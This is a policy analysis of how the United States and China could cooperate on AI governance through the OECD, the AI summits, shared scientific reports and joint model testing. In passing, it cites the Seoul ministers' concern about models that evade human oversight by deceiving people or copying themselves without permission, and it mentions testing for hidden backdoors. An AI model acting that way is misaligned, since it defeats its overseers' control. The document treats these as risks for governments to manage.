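China's record on tax is a good guide to what would persuade it to accept invitations to more than single meetings. In July 2013 the Council invited it to become an Associate in the project against profit shifting, in which companies move profits on paper to countries with low taxes. China accepted 20 days later. It took about five weeks to accept the same status in the working party on exchanging tax information in 2014, and just over three months to accept it in a forum of tax administrations in 2024. It had left a lesser offer in the digital committee open for almost 17 years. The Chinese government can evidently accept quickly when a ministry wants to take part.

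The tax work also shows that China will supply information on some subjects. Associates in the working party on tax information are expected to help other tax authorities, including through the automatic exchange of data on financial accounts. Associates in the forum commit to providing statistics on their tax administration. Chinese officials could see what they got in return, which was a place in drafting international rules and a way to learn about money that Chinese taxpayers keep abroad.

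In June 2022 the OECD Council invited China to join a forum that compares countries' policies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Argentina, Singapore and South Africa accepted in 2023. China and India had not accepted by late 2025. China could afford the 50,000-euro fee for large economies, but its officials would have had to supply data for a comparison that might be used to criticise Chinese policy, and the forum gave them no chance to shape new rules.

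The OECD's ordinary AI work looks more like the climate forum than the tax project, because governments mostly report and compare their policies. This makes China's long silence unsurprising and suggests that another general invitation, even a warm one, will probably fail.

The better plan is to invite China to help draft a single text. The Council's rules allow a non-member to become an Associate in one project or in the discussion of one legal text, without accepting the 13 texts that the digital committee requires. The Council must agree, so the United States could block the invitation. The OECD did something similar when it revised its corporate governance principles in 2014 and 2015. It invited all G20 countries, including China, to take part on an equal footing with its members, and G20 leaders endorsed the result.

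A suitable AI project would be a short guide to proving that a company can shut down an AI system safely. If regulators in several countries accepted the same evidence, a Chinese developer could prepare it once for all of them. American developers would get the same benefit in China if Beijing recognised the guide. The Chinese government would therefore have a commercial reason to take part, and if it did, it could no longer say that others had written the rules without it.

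The next revision of the AI Recommendation, which could follow the committee's report due by 2029, would be a larger opportunity. If members want Chinese officials to take part, they should invite them before a draft exists. The committee can use a 15-day written procedure to invite a country to talks about a legal text as an Invitee, although any member can send the question to a full discussion.

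Joint drafting could produce an empty text if each side removes every clause that would inconvenience it. American delegates should decide beforehand which clauses they need, such as a time limit for stopping a dangerous system. They can then test the draft against the short cases. If no company in either country could violate the draft, the project has achieved nothing.

### Signs of empty participation

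Both governments could fill seats without doing any work. On the Chinese side, the signs would be fairly easy to see:

- Chinese delegates attend for a year, but China has entered nothing new in the policy database after two rounds of the survey.
- The embassy in Paris sends diplomats, and nobody comes from the ministries and regulators that write and enforce China's AI rules.
- China reports strategies and spending but leaves out enforcement, such as how often regulators have ordered a company to correct a model.
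- Chinese officials cite their adherence in speeches at the UN but do not answer the questionnaire for the 2029 report.
- China neither proposes an agenda item nor comments on a draft before the committee's two-year review.

No single item on the list proves bad faith, because some OECD members also report late and send junior delegates. Brazil and South Africa are fairer comparisons than Germany or Japan because, like China, they take part without being members. If China reports about as much as Brazil and South Africa do, its participation is ordinary for a non-member.

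The United States could also make Chinese participation meaningless. Its delegates could ask the chair to close every substantive discussion to partners, leave Chinese comments on drafts unanswered or let a Chinese application to the GPAI wait indefinitely. The Secretariat could expose this by recording how many AI items were closed to partners at each meeting and how long each application had waited. If most of the AI agenda became confidential soon after China accepted the 2006 invitation, Chinese officials would have good reason to stop attending.

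## Getting both signatures on a summit declaration

Signing a summit declaration should be easier for the United States and China than most of what they could do together at the OECD, because signatories pay no fee, file no reports and face no review. Yet the two countries have endorsed the same declaration at only two of the four summits, Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. China signed neither of the main texts that governments adopted in Seoul in 2024, and the United States did not sign the main text from Paris in 2025. Some reports of the summits contradict this record, but the official lists confirm it.

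### Bletchley Park, 2023

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China against the wishes of some members of his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied in the week before the summit that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to include all the leading AI powers.

China attended only part of the meeting. The organisers invited it to the ministers' sessions but not to the leaders' session on the second day, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024). Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo attended for the United States.

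The leaders' session produced the more practical result. Ten countries, including Britain and the United States, agreed with leading companies on a framework for government testing of new models, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. China was not part of this agreement, which led most directly to joint testing.

The British government published the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit, while the Chinese delegation was there. Officials must have settled the wording beforehand, because the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) quotes the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, calling it a first step "as we begin" two days of talks. The official list has 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in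 October 2024.

Neither government gave up much by signing. They acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but promised only to study the risks together, support an international research network, write their own policies and meet again in 2024. They would act on a risk only "as appropriate". Each also got something it wanted, because the signatories endorsed regulation that favours innovation, which suited American companies, and help for developing countries to build AI capacity, which China had called for two weeks earlier.

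### Seoul, 2024

China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, but it probably never had the chance. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted it at a video meeting on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The organisers again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, held the next day. The declaration would have been awkward for Beijing in any case, because in it the leaders promised to promote democratic values and supported a code of conduct for AI developers written by the G7, a group of rich democracies.

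China had a chance to accept the ministers' statement. Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the European Union adopted it on 22 May. Chinese officials attended in person and took part in the discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists 19 governments as the main participants in the ministers' sessions. Of these, only China did not adopt the statement.

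The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) reported that Chinese representatives had signed it. The official list shows this is wrong, and The Independent reported at the time that China had not signed.

Chinese officials do not seem to have explained their decision in public. The language on human rights is unlikely to be the reason, because China had accepted similar words at Bletchley Park, and the ministers did not mention democratic values. They did add three things that were missing from the Bletchley Declaration:

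- Governments should promote "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that companies develop in their countries and that could pose severe risks.
- AI safety institutes would share test data and work together on guidelines for testing.
- Governments would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, aiming to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

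Any of these could have given foreigners a say in whether a Chinese model was dangerous. The ministers also gave the UN no part in the work on thresholds. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what Chinese officials have said elsewhere about safety findings and the UN. Thresholds as such can't have been unacceptable in China, because Zhipu promised to set its own at the same summit.

The ministers were also more specific than the Bletchley signatories about what counts as a severe risk. They named models that could substantially help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

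### Paris, 2025

France greatly expanded the third summit, which it co-chaired with India, to include participants from more than 100 countries. China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who far outranked Wu and told the summit that China was willing to work with other countries on AI. The United States sent Vice President Vance, who warned against working with "authoritarian regimes", which most listeners took to mean China.

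The French presidency's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists China as a signatory, but not the United States or Britain. Newspapers, including The Brussels Times in *Paris Summit* (2025), reported 58 signatory countries. The presidency's first list has 58 entries, but Estonia appears twice, so there were 57 signatory countries on the day.

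Much of the text suited Beijing. The signatories reaffirmed their support for the UN's planned Global Dialogue and scientific panel, and wanted to help developing countries build AI capacity. They looked forward to the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event that China hosts in Shanghai. China signed even though the signatories also wanted AI to be "human rights based".

Other parts suited Washington much less. The signatories wanted to avoid market concentration, which at present mostly means the dominance of American companies. They also linked AI governance to gender equality and environmental sustainability, and called for more international coordination. The US government did not publish a list of objections, but Vance spoke at the summit against excessive regulation, and the refusal to sign fitted the administration's wider opposition to global governance. Britain said it refused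 because the text did not go far enough on global governance or address national security.

The timing probably hurt too. Trump had been in office for three weeks when the summit opened, and EU governments had already voted to endorse the text by the evening of 6 February, four days earlier, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Trump's officials inherited an almost finished negotiation and could do little except accept or refuse the result.

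The signatories committed to very little on safety. They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and said they would keep working on AI transparency and on risks to "information integrity", but they did not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. The most concrete project was a platform for AI in the public interest. Nine countries founded it, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, but not China.

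### New Delhi, 2026

India invited an even wider group to the next summit, in February 2026. Both governments endorsed the declaration, even though the meeting fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, an inconvenient time for Chinese officials, and Kratsios attacked global governance in his speech.

Journalists had expected the New Delhi Declaration on Friday 20 February, but the organisers published it late on Saturday, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The wording does not seem to have caused the delay, since the final version has only small corrections to the draft that EU officials received on 10 February, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). India was probably still collecting endorsements.

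Reports conflict on how many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, mainly because journalists counted at different times. On 21 February, India's public broadcaster reported that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these were 86 countries and two organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

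Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 endorsers, according to Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives a figure of 89 countries, which matches that total once the two endorsing organisations are added. The full list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, so one more country evidently joined later. The figure to cite is 90 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China and the United States are both on the list.

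Both governments could sign easily because the drafters had removed nearly everything that either might dispute. The text does not mention human rights, market concentration or the UN, and it omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were both in the title of the Paris statement. The drafters added a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty", which both governments like, and used the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that India and its partners had prepared, such as a charter on access to AI resources and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, and they don't have to join any of them.

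### Wording, host or domestic politics

The wording of the texts fits the two countries' signing decisions fairly well. China declined the text with the most detail on testing, and the United States declined the one with the most on inequality, market power and global governance. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which had little on any of these subjects.

China did something similar at two summits on military AI. In 2023 it was one of about 60 countries that endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague. In 2024 it opted out of a blueprint that the Dutch defence minister described as a more concrete step, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

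A government's stated objection to wording may not be its real one. Britain said the Paris text contained too little on governance and national security. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains less on governance and nothing on national security. Britain may have refused to sign in Paris mainly to avoid disagreeing publicly with the new US administration.

The choice of host explains less about whether both countries sign. China signed at the summit Britain hosted, but not at the one Britain co-hosted with South Korea in 2024. The United States refused to sign at the summit India co-chaired, but agreed at the one India hosted. Bad relations with South Korea are an unlikely reason for China's decision in 2024, since Premier Li Qiang travelled to Seoul a few days later to meet the leaders of South Korea and Japan.

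A summit's host decides who may attend each session, and this may have mattered in Seoul. At Bletchley Park, Chinese ministers could sign the summit's main text. In Seoul, the main text came from a leaders' session that excluded China, so Chinese officials could sign only the less prominent ministers' statement. They might have declined to sign it for that reason, whatever the statement contained.

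The change of president is the most obvious explanation for the American change between Seoul and Paris, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same administration endorsed a summit text a year later. Domestic politics also does little to explain China's change between Bletchley Park and Seoul, since the country had the same leaders at both summits.

Four summits are too few to show which explanation matters most. Each country has held back at only one of them, so anything unusual about that summit will seem to explain the decision. The host, the kind of text and the American president also all changed between Seoul and Paris. The military summits have the same problem, because the blueprint's more detailed wording coincided with a new host, South Korea.

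Each government's comments on successive drafts would be better evidence, as would accounts from diplomats who took part of which phrases their ministers objected to, and when. Until someone publishes these, the sensible course for a host is to work on the wording, timing and seating, since it cannot change anyone's domestic politics.

### What the texts contain on severe risks

The five main texts differ greatly in how they treat severe risks from frontier AI:

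| Text | United States | China | Severe risks from frontier AI | What the signatories said they would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Study the risks together, support research, write their own policies, meet again |
| Seoul Declaration, leaders, 2024 | Signed | Not invited to the session | Frontier AI by name, but no particular severe risk | Promote cooperation between institutes |
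| Seoul statement, ministers, 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals by the next summit |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | None | Continue work on transparency and information integrity; start the UN Dialogue |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | None; the words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear | Continue to cooperate; take note of voluntary projects |

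The two texts that both countries signed differ greatly on the dangers of AI. At Bletchley Park they agreed that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and in New Delhi they agreed only that "potential security aspects" deserved more study. A host could therefore include catastrophic risk and still get both signatures, at least in 2023.

Adding a specific task to a summit text may make it harder to sign, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out the task. The United States and China have never signed the same summit text with a deadline for acting on severe risks. Only the Seoul ministers' statement set such a deadline. China did not sign the statement, and the signatories let the deadline pass without mentioning it in Paris.

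The texts have become weaker mainly for reasons other than the need for both signatures. The Paris text has almost as little on severe risk as the New Delhi one, though China signed it and the United States did not. It probably mattered more that France and India wanted to talk about growth and access to AI, and that the number of countries rose from 28 to 90. Most of those 90 governments have no company that builds frontier models, so they have less reason to argue for strict wording on such models.

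### The Geneva summit of 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The summit's two priorities are using AI to bring prosperity to everyone and making its use trustworthy, responsible and safe.

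The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to oversee the preparations. It will hold public events and consultations beforehand, and it says sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, will be a partner, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

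Switzerland had not published a list of invited governments when it announced the theme in August 2026. Its officials have stressed inclusivity and neutrality, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), so it will almost certainly invite both the United States and China. It is less clear whether both will have a place in every session.

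The Swiss government has also not said what kind of text it wants. In 2025 it hoped to highlight international law and fundamental rights. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin spoke of building commonly accepted global rules, which American officials would probably take to mean global governance. The August announcement mentions neither goal, perhaps because the government wants to keep its options open.

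#### When to show the draft to both governments

Gianotti's team should send the first draft to Washington and Beijing at the same time, well before the summit. At Bletchley Park, in Paris and in New Delhi, officials had settled the wording before the ministers or leaders met. A government that objects in June 2027 will probably be too late to change anything.

The two delegations could conveniently settle the last phrases when the UN's Global Dialogue meets in New York in May. An early draft can leak, which could force each government to defend a hard position in public. The timetable has failed if either government says it received a finished text, as Trump's officials could have said in Paris.

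#### How to describe severe risks

The safest choice is to reuse the Bletchley Park wording on serious and catastrophic harm. China has already accepted it and would have to explain why if it now refused. American officials could object that the Biden administration signed it, but they may be more open to it than in 2025, given Trump's recent talks with Xi on AI.

The drafters will learn early whether this works. If either government asks to replace "harm" with a phrase like New Delhi's "security aspects", the drafters should ask why. They could also offer to name only cyberattacks and biological weapons, which both governments have reason to fear.

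#### Whether to include a task

One small task with a deadline would make the declaration more useful than a longer list of principles would. For example, each signatory could publish, before the 2028 summit, which public authority can order a company to stop a dangerous AI system and under what law. China could answer easily, but the United States might have to report that no federal office has a general power of this kind. That would be useful to know, but it might also lead Washington to refuse.

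Governments could defeat the purpose of the commitment by publishing a general description of their AI policies, so the drafters should ask for the name of an office and the title of a law, which anyone can check. If neither country has published them by the time the United Arab Emirates sends out its agenda, the commitment will have failed.

#### One text or two

The Swiss could put the points everyone accepts in a declaration and leave more detailed work, such as testing, to an annex for governments that want it. This worked at Bletchley Park, where China signed the declaration and ten other countries agreed separately on testing. It worked less well in Seoul, where the smaller group agreed to the more important text.

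An annex that only America's allies sign would support China's complaint about exclusive clubs. The Swiss could reduce this problem by showing the annex to every government at the start and letting any of them join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. If only members of the network of AI safety institutes sign, the annex will not have brought China any closer to joint testing.

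#### Which phrases to keep

The drafters shouldn't drop references to human rights to please Beijing, since China signed two declarations that include them. They will have more trouble with Washington over gender equality, market concentration or a stronger role for the UN. Swiss officials should also avoid the phrase "rules-based international order", which Chinese diplomats take to mean rules that the West wrote. "International law" would be easier for China to accept.

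Both governments have endorsed the New Delhi phrase about national sovereignty, so the declaration could place it next to a firmer sentence on risk. A note that some governments call AI "super intelligence" should be enough to resolve the difference in terminology.

#### What to do if one country refuses

The Swiss also need to decide how weak a text they would accept to get both signatures. A second declaration like New Delhi's would add almost nothing to the first. If either country rejects any mention of severe risk, the Swiss could publish the stronger text with the governments that support it and let others sign later. The government that refused could then join after an election or a change of policy, without a new negotiation.

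If the United States or China refused to sign a stronger text, that government might send a junior delegation in 2028 or none at all. The Swiss could reduce this risk by issuing a separate chair's summary of what everyone in Geneva agreed on.

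## Agreeing on the scientific evidence about AI risks

A declaration on severe risks means more if the governments that sign it accept the same evidence about those risks. To that end, the governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the UN's newer scientific panel on AI. The Chinese government takes part in the report and seems to support the panel. The American government now backs neither, although American scientists contribute to both.

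### How the International AI Safety Report works

Independent experts write the report, which summarizes existing research and makes no policy recommendations. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), Bengio, as chair, decides the scope, chooses the writers and settles the final wording.

Governments contribute through the Expert Advisory Panel. The countries invited to Bletchley Park and three international bodies may each nominate one member. The members comment on drafts and, according to the UK government, promote the findings in their own countries. Some are not officials, including China's nominee, who is a professor, and Japan's, who is an executive at Sony. Bengio also picks a separate group of senior advisers, which has included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in every edition.

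The OECD had no nominee for the interim International AI Safety Report of May 2024 but had one by January 2025. A Chinese nominee and an OECD nominee therefore already comment on the same drafts, and China needs no formal status at the OECD for this. The 2026 report also uses new OECD research on how AI might develop.

Bengio and the secretariat first look for consensus among the panel. If they can't find it, Bengio decides, and members who still disagree can put their views in a footnote or an appendix. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) includes objections from Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, under the heading "Differing views". The UK government wrote these rules for the first report but was still describing the same way of handling dissent in July 2025.

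Neither Beijing nor Washington can block a sentence in the report, though each can record an objection. This lets the writers work quickly and say unwelcome things. The drawback is that no government has to stand by the report, and the writers state in every edition that it doesn't represent the views of the governments that supported it.

### Who represented China and the United States

| Edition | China's nominee | United States' nominee |
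|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Saif M. Khan, Department of Commerce |
| First full report, January 2025 | Yi Zeng | Saif M. Khan |
| Panel for the second report, as of July 2025 | Yi Zeng | Abby Warren, Department of Commerce |
| Second full report, February 2026 | A nominee, not named in the report itself | None |

The United States dropped out of the panel behind the International AI Safety Report late. Two short updates to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), on capabilities in October and safeguards in November, still counted 30 countries on the panel. The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed 29, with only the United States missing. Its phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN, so it would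 be wrong to cite the report as backed by 30 countries.

When the report came out, Bengio said that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department did not explain why. The officials may have disliked the contents, or the administration may have been withdrawing from this kind of international work. The second seems more likely, because the United States also voted against the UN panel's members that month, before the panel had published anything.

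The refusal does little damage to the science. Many of the writers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the report. But no American official is now responsible for promoting the findings in Washington, and a Chinese official asked to act on them can reply that the country with the most advanced models has not accepted the report.

China's support is also incomplete. Its government takes part, but no Chinese company was among the industry reviewers in 2026, whereas American companies take part without their government. Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, according to the UK government. Export controls may have contributed to the change, since Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List in the month the 2025 edition came out, but the 2026 edition gives no reason.

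It is hard to say how much the report matters in Beijing, since nominating a professor takes a government almost no effort. But participants in the Brookings discussion had noticed the report's categories of risk in Chinese law, and the state newspaper China Daily covered the 2026 edition.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to the United Nations. Secretary-General Guterres selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

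China and the United States each have two members on the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Song Haitao, one of the Chinese members, spoke up for China's work through the UN. Some members from other countries work for American companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists an Ethiopian at Microsoft and a Frenchwoman at Google DeepMind.

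On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China almost certainly voted in favour, since it neither opposed the list nor abstained. Assembly appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States insisted on one. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that the United States strongly objected to the panel's creation. Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted that there had been a vote, according to the United Nations.

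The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, and plans a fuller one for 2027. It covers much more than the International AI Safety Report does, including education, farming, culture, human rights and child safety. It leaves out military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. The panel warned that the evidence on the wider economy and the environment was too uneven for firm conclusions.

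Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) repeated Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Chinese state media would be unlikely to repeat this warning if Beijing objected to it.

### Two panels, one body of evidence

China is represented in both the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, while the American government has distanced itself from both. Having two panels could still let each government cite the one it prefers. Beijing might quote the UN panel on how few countries have large amounts of computing power, and Washington might quote the International AI Safety Report on cyberattacks.

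The panels also share a chair and have tried to divide the work. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel. It still covers the risks that arise with the most capable models. Those risks most concern the United States and China, the two countries that build these models.

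The two reports roughly agree where they overlap. Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of less than eight months. The UN panel put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Both probably relied on much the same measurements, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the figure is right. It is better evidence that a Chinese official reading one report and an American official reading the other would learn the same thing.

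Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He has warned publicly about the dangers of AI for years, so a government that thinks he exaggerates can dismiss both reports at once. The UN panel's other chair, Maria Ressa, is a journalist and can do little to answer that objection on technical questions. Choosing a chair with a different view of the risks for the next International AI Safety Report would help more, as would including a few prominent sceptics among its writers.

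The two panels are therefore more like a shared body of evidence than rival sources, but only for scientists. For the governments to share that evidence, the United States would have to say which findings it accepts.

### The climate panel's method

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) solves this problem by making governments approve the findings. Scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from member governments then go through the summary line by line until nobody objects to any sentence, and the scientists can refuse wording that their chapters do not support. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily deny it later.

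The UK government said in 2024 that good practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the rules for Bengio's report. But the government left the final wording to the chair, and members of the UN's scientific panel on AI also write their own findings. There are good reasons why neither adopted the IPCC's requirement that governments approve its reports.

The first is speed. A full round of IPCC reports takes about seven years. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete kept doubling every four to seven months, the UN panel's figure, it would grow at least 4,000-fold in that time. The trend may well not last, but even one year of it would mean a threefold to eightfold increase. Bengio's writers finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in late January, OpenAI announced results so much better that Bengio had to add a note about them. Weeks of sentence-by-sentence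 negotiation would add to the delay. Approval already takes up a lot of the IPCC's time. Some delegations told it that the approval sessions planned for the following year left little room even to review its own principles.

Evidence about AI is also harder for delegates to check than evidence about the climate. Thousands of weather stations and satellites measure the climate, and much of the data is public. The UN panel pointed out that much of what outsiders know about a new model's safety comes from limited test results that its developer chose to publish. Delegates could also spend days agreeing on a sentence about a model that the company replaces before the report is published.

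The last reason is that if every government had to agree on the text, Washington could strike out sentences about American companies and Beijing could do the same for Chinese ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that two-thirds approval should be enough for the UN panel's report. This would prevent a single government from holding up the work, but a text adopted over American objections would not give the two countries evidence they both accept.

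The IPCC's experience still supports giving governments some role in the process. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels need both freedom from political influence and political legitimacy. Bengio's report has a great deal of that freedom, but the United States has withheld some of the legitimacy the report needs.

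### Steps open to both governments

The easiest step is for the United States to nominate an adviser to the next International AI Safety Report. It would not have to accept a UN role, pay a fee or endorse the text, and a nominee who thought the writers had exaggerated a risk could say so in an appendix. The rules call for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but the British secretariat shouldn't wait for the Geneva summit in June 2027, because the writers may already have a draft by then. The seat would be worth little if the nominee made no comments and no American agency ever cited the report. Outsiders could look for citations themselves and ask the secretariat whether the nominee had commented.

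Both governments could also respond to a few findings without approving the whole text. Bengio's team could pick about ten statements, for example on how much AI helps people attack computer networks, and set a deadline for reviewing each one. Each government would then publicly accept each statement, dispute it for a stated reason, or say it has no view. The answers would show negotiators where the two sides disagree about facts and where they disagree only about policy. If American officials did not want to take part through an international body, they could do this in bilateral talks with China.

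This would fail if the writers chose statements that nobody could dispute. If both governments accepted all ten within a week, the list would probably be too bland. Several "no view" answers would be a worse sign, because they would mean that officials had not read the evidence or did not want to be tied to it.

Britain and the other countries still have to choose a permanent international home for the report. Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until they do, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The OECD has the staff and already contributes research, but China has no vote there and could reasonably see the move as a step backwards. Moving the report to the UN would suit Beijing but probably end any chance of American support. Leaving it in Britain, with Bengio's institute in Montréal sharing the work, is the least bad choice while the American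 and Chinese governments are so far apart. If China too stopped nominating an adviser, the report would lose its main advantage over an assessment Western governments could write by themselves.

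## Testing AI models together

Reports on AI risks rely heavily on test results, and governments would probably trust those results more if their own experts had helped produce them. The network of AI safety institutes already organises joint tests, but China is not a member. China now has an official counterpart to the institutes, so it could run a test with an American body without joining the network. Both governments would have to agree on a subject that neither treats as secret.

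### The network and its American member

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science that leaders issued in Seoul on 21 May 2024, at the session to which China was not invited. The members launched the network in San Francisco that November, according to its mission statement (2024). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

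Britain took over as coordinator of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network works mainly on how to measure AI. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guide for outside evaluators. AISI says the guide covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping proper records. The next guides will focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

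In October 2026 the network's American member became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the presidential order on terminology described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that are in tension with each other. The centre must test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It must also assess foreign adversaries' systems, look for hidden "backdoors" in them, track their adoption abroad and help secure American "dominance" of international standards.

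CAISI has already evaluated models from DeepSeek, according to NIST. It has also evaluated GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026 under its new name, Z.ai. A Chinese institute that received an invitation from CAISI could reasonably wonder whether it would be a partner in the testing or the subject of it.

CAISI also holds confidential information from AI companies. By June 2026 it had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those companies would want assurance that nothing they had shown the centre could reach a Chinese partner.

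### China's counterpart

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit in February 2025. The Chinese name calls it a research network, which is more accurate than "association". Eight institutions founded it:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), two research bodies under the industry ministry;
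- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation.

The most detailed account of CnAISDA is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews. It reports that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in talks abroad and that it did not test models itself. The researchers believed CnAISDA's leaders when they said they had the government's support, but the exact relationship was unclear. Tsinghua supplies CnAISDA's address, telephone number and several of its best-known experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan. In 2025 the newsletter Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat.

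This arrangement suited the Chinese government because several groups had wanted to be China's institute. Organisations with similar names appeared in Beijing and Shanghai during 2024, and the government could include most of the leading research bodies without choosing one over the others.

A foreign institute that wants to run a test therefore needs to work with one of the members. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy all evaluate models, although Singer and colleagues found the quality of the work hard to judge. The Beijing Academy is a poor partner for an American agency because it is on the Entity List. CCID does work for the military industry, which is another reason for an American agency to sign with a single member rather than with CnAISDA as a whole.

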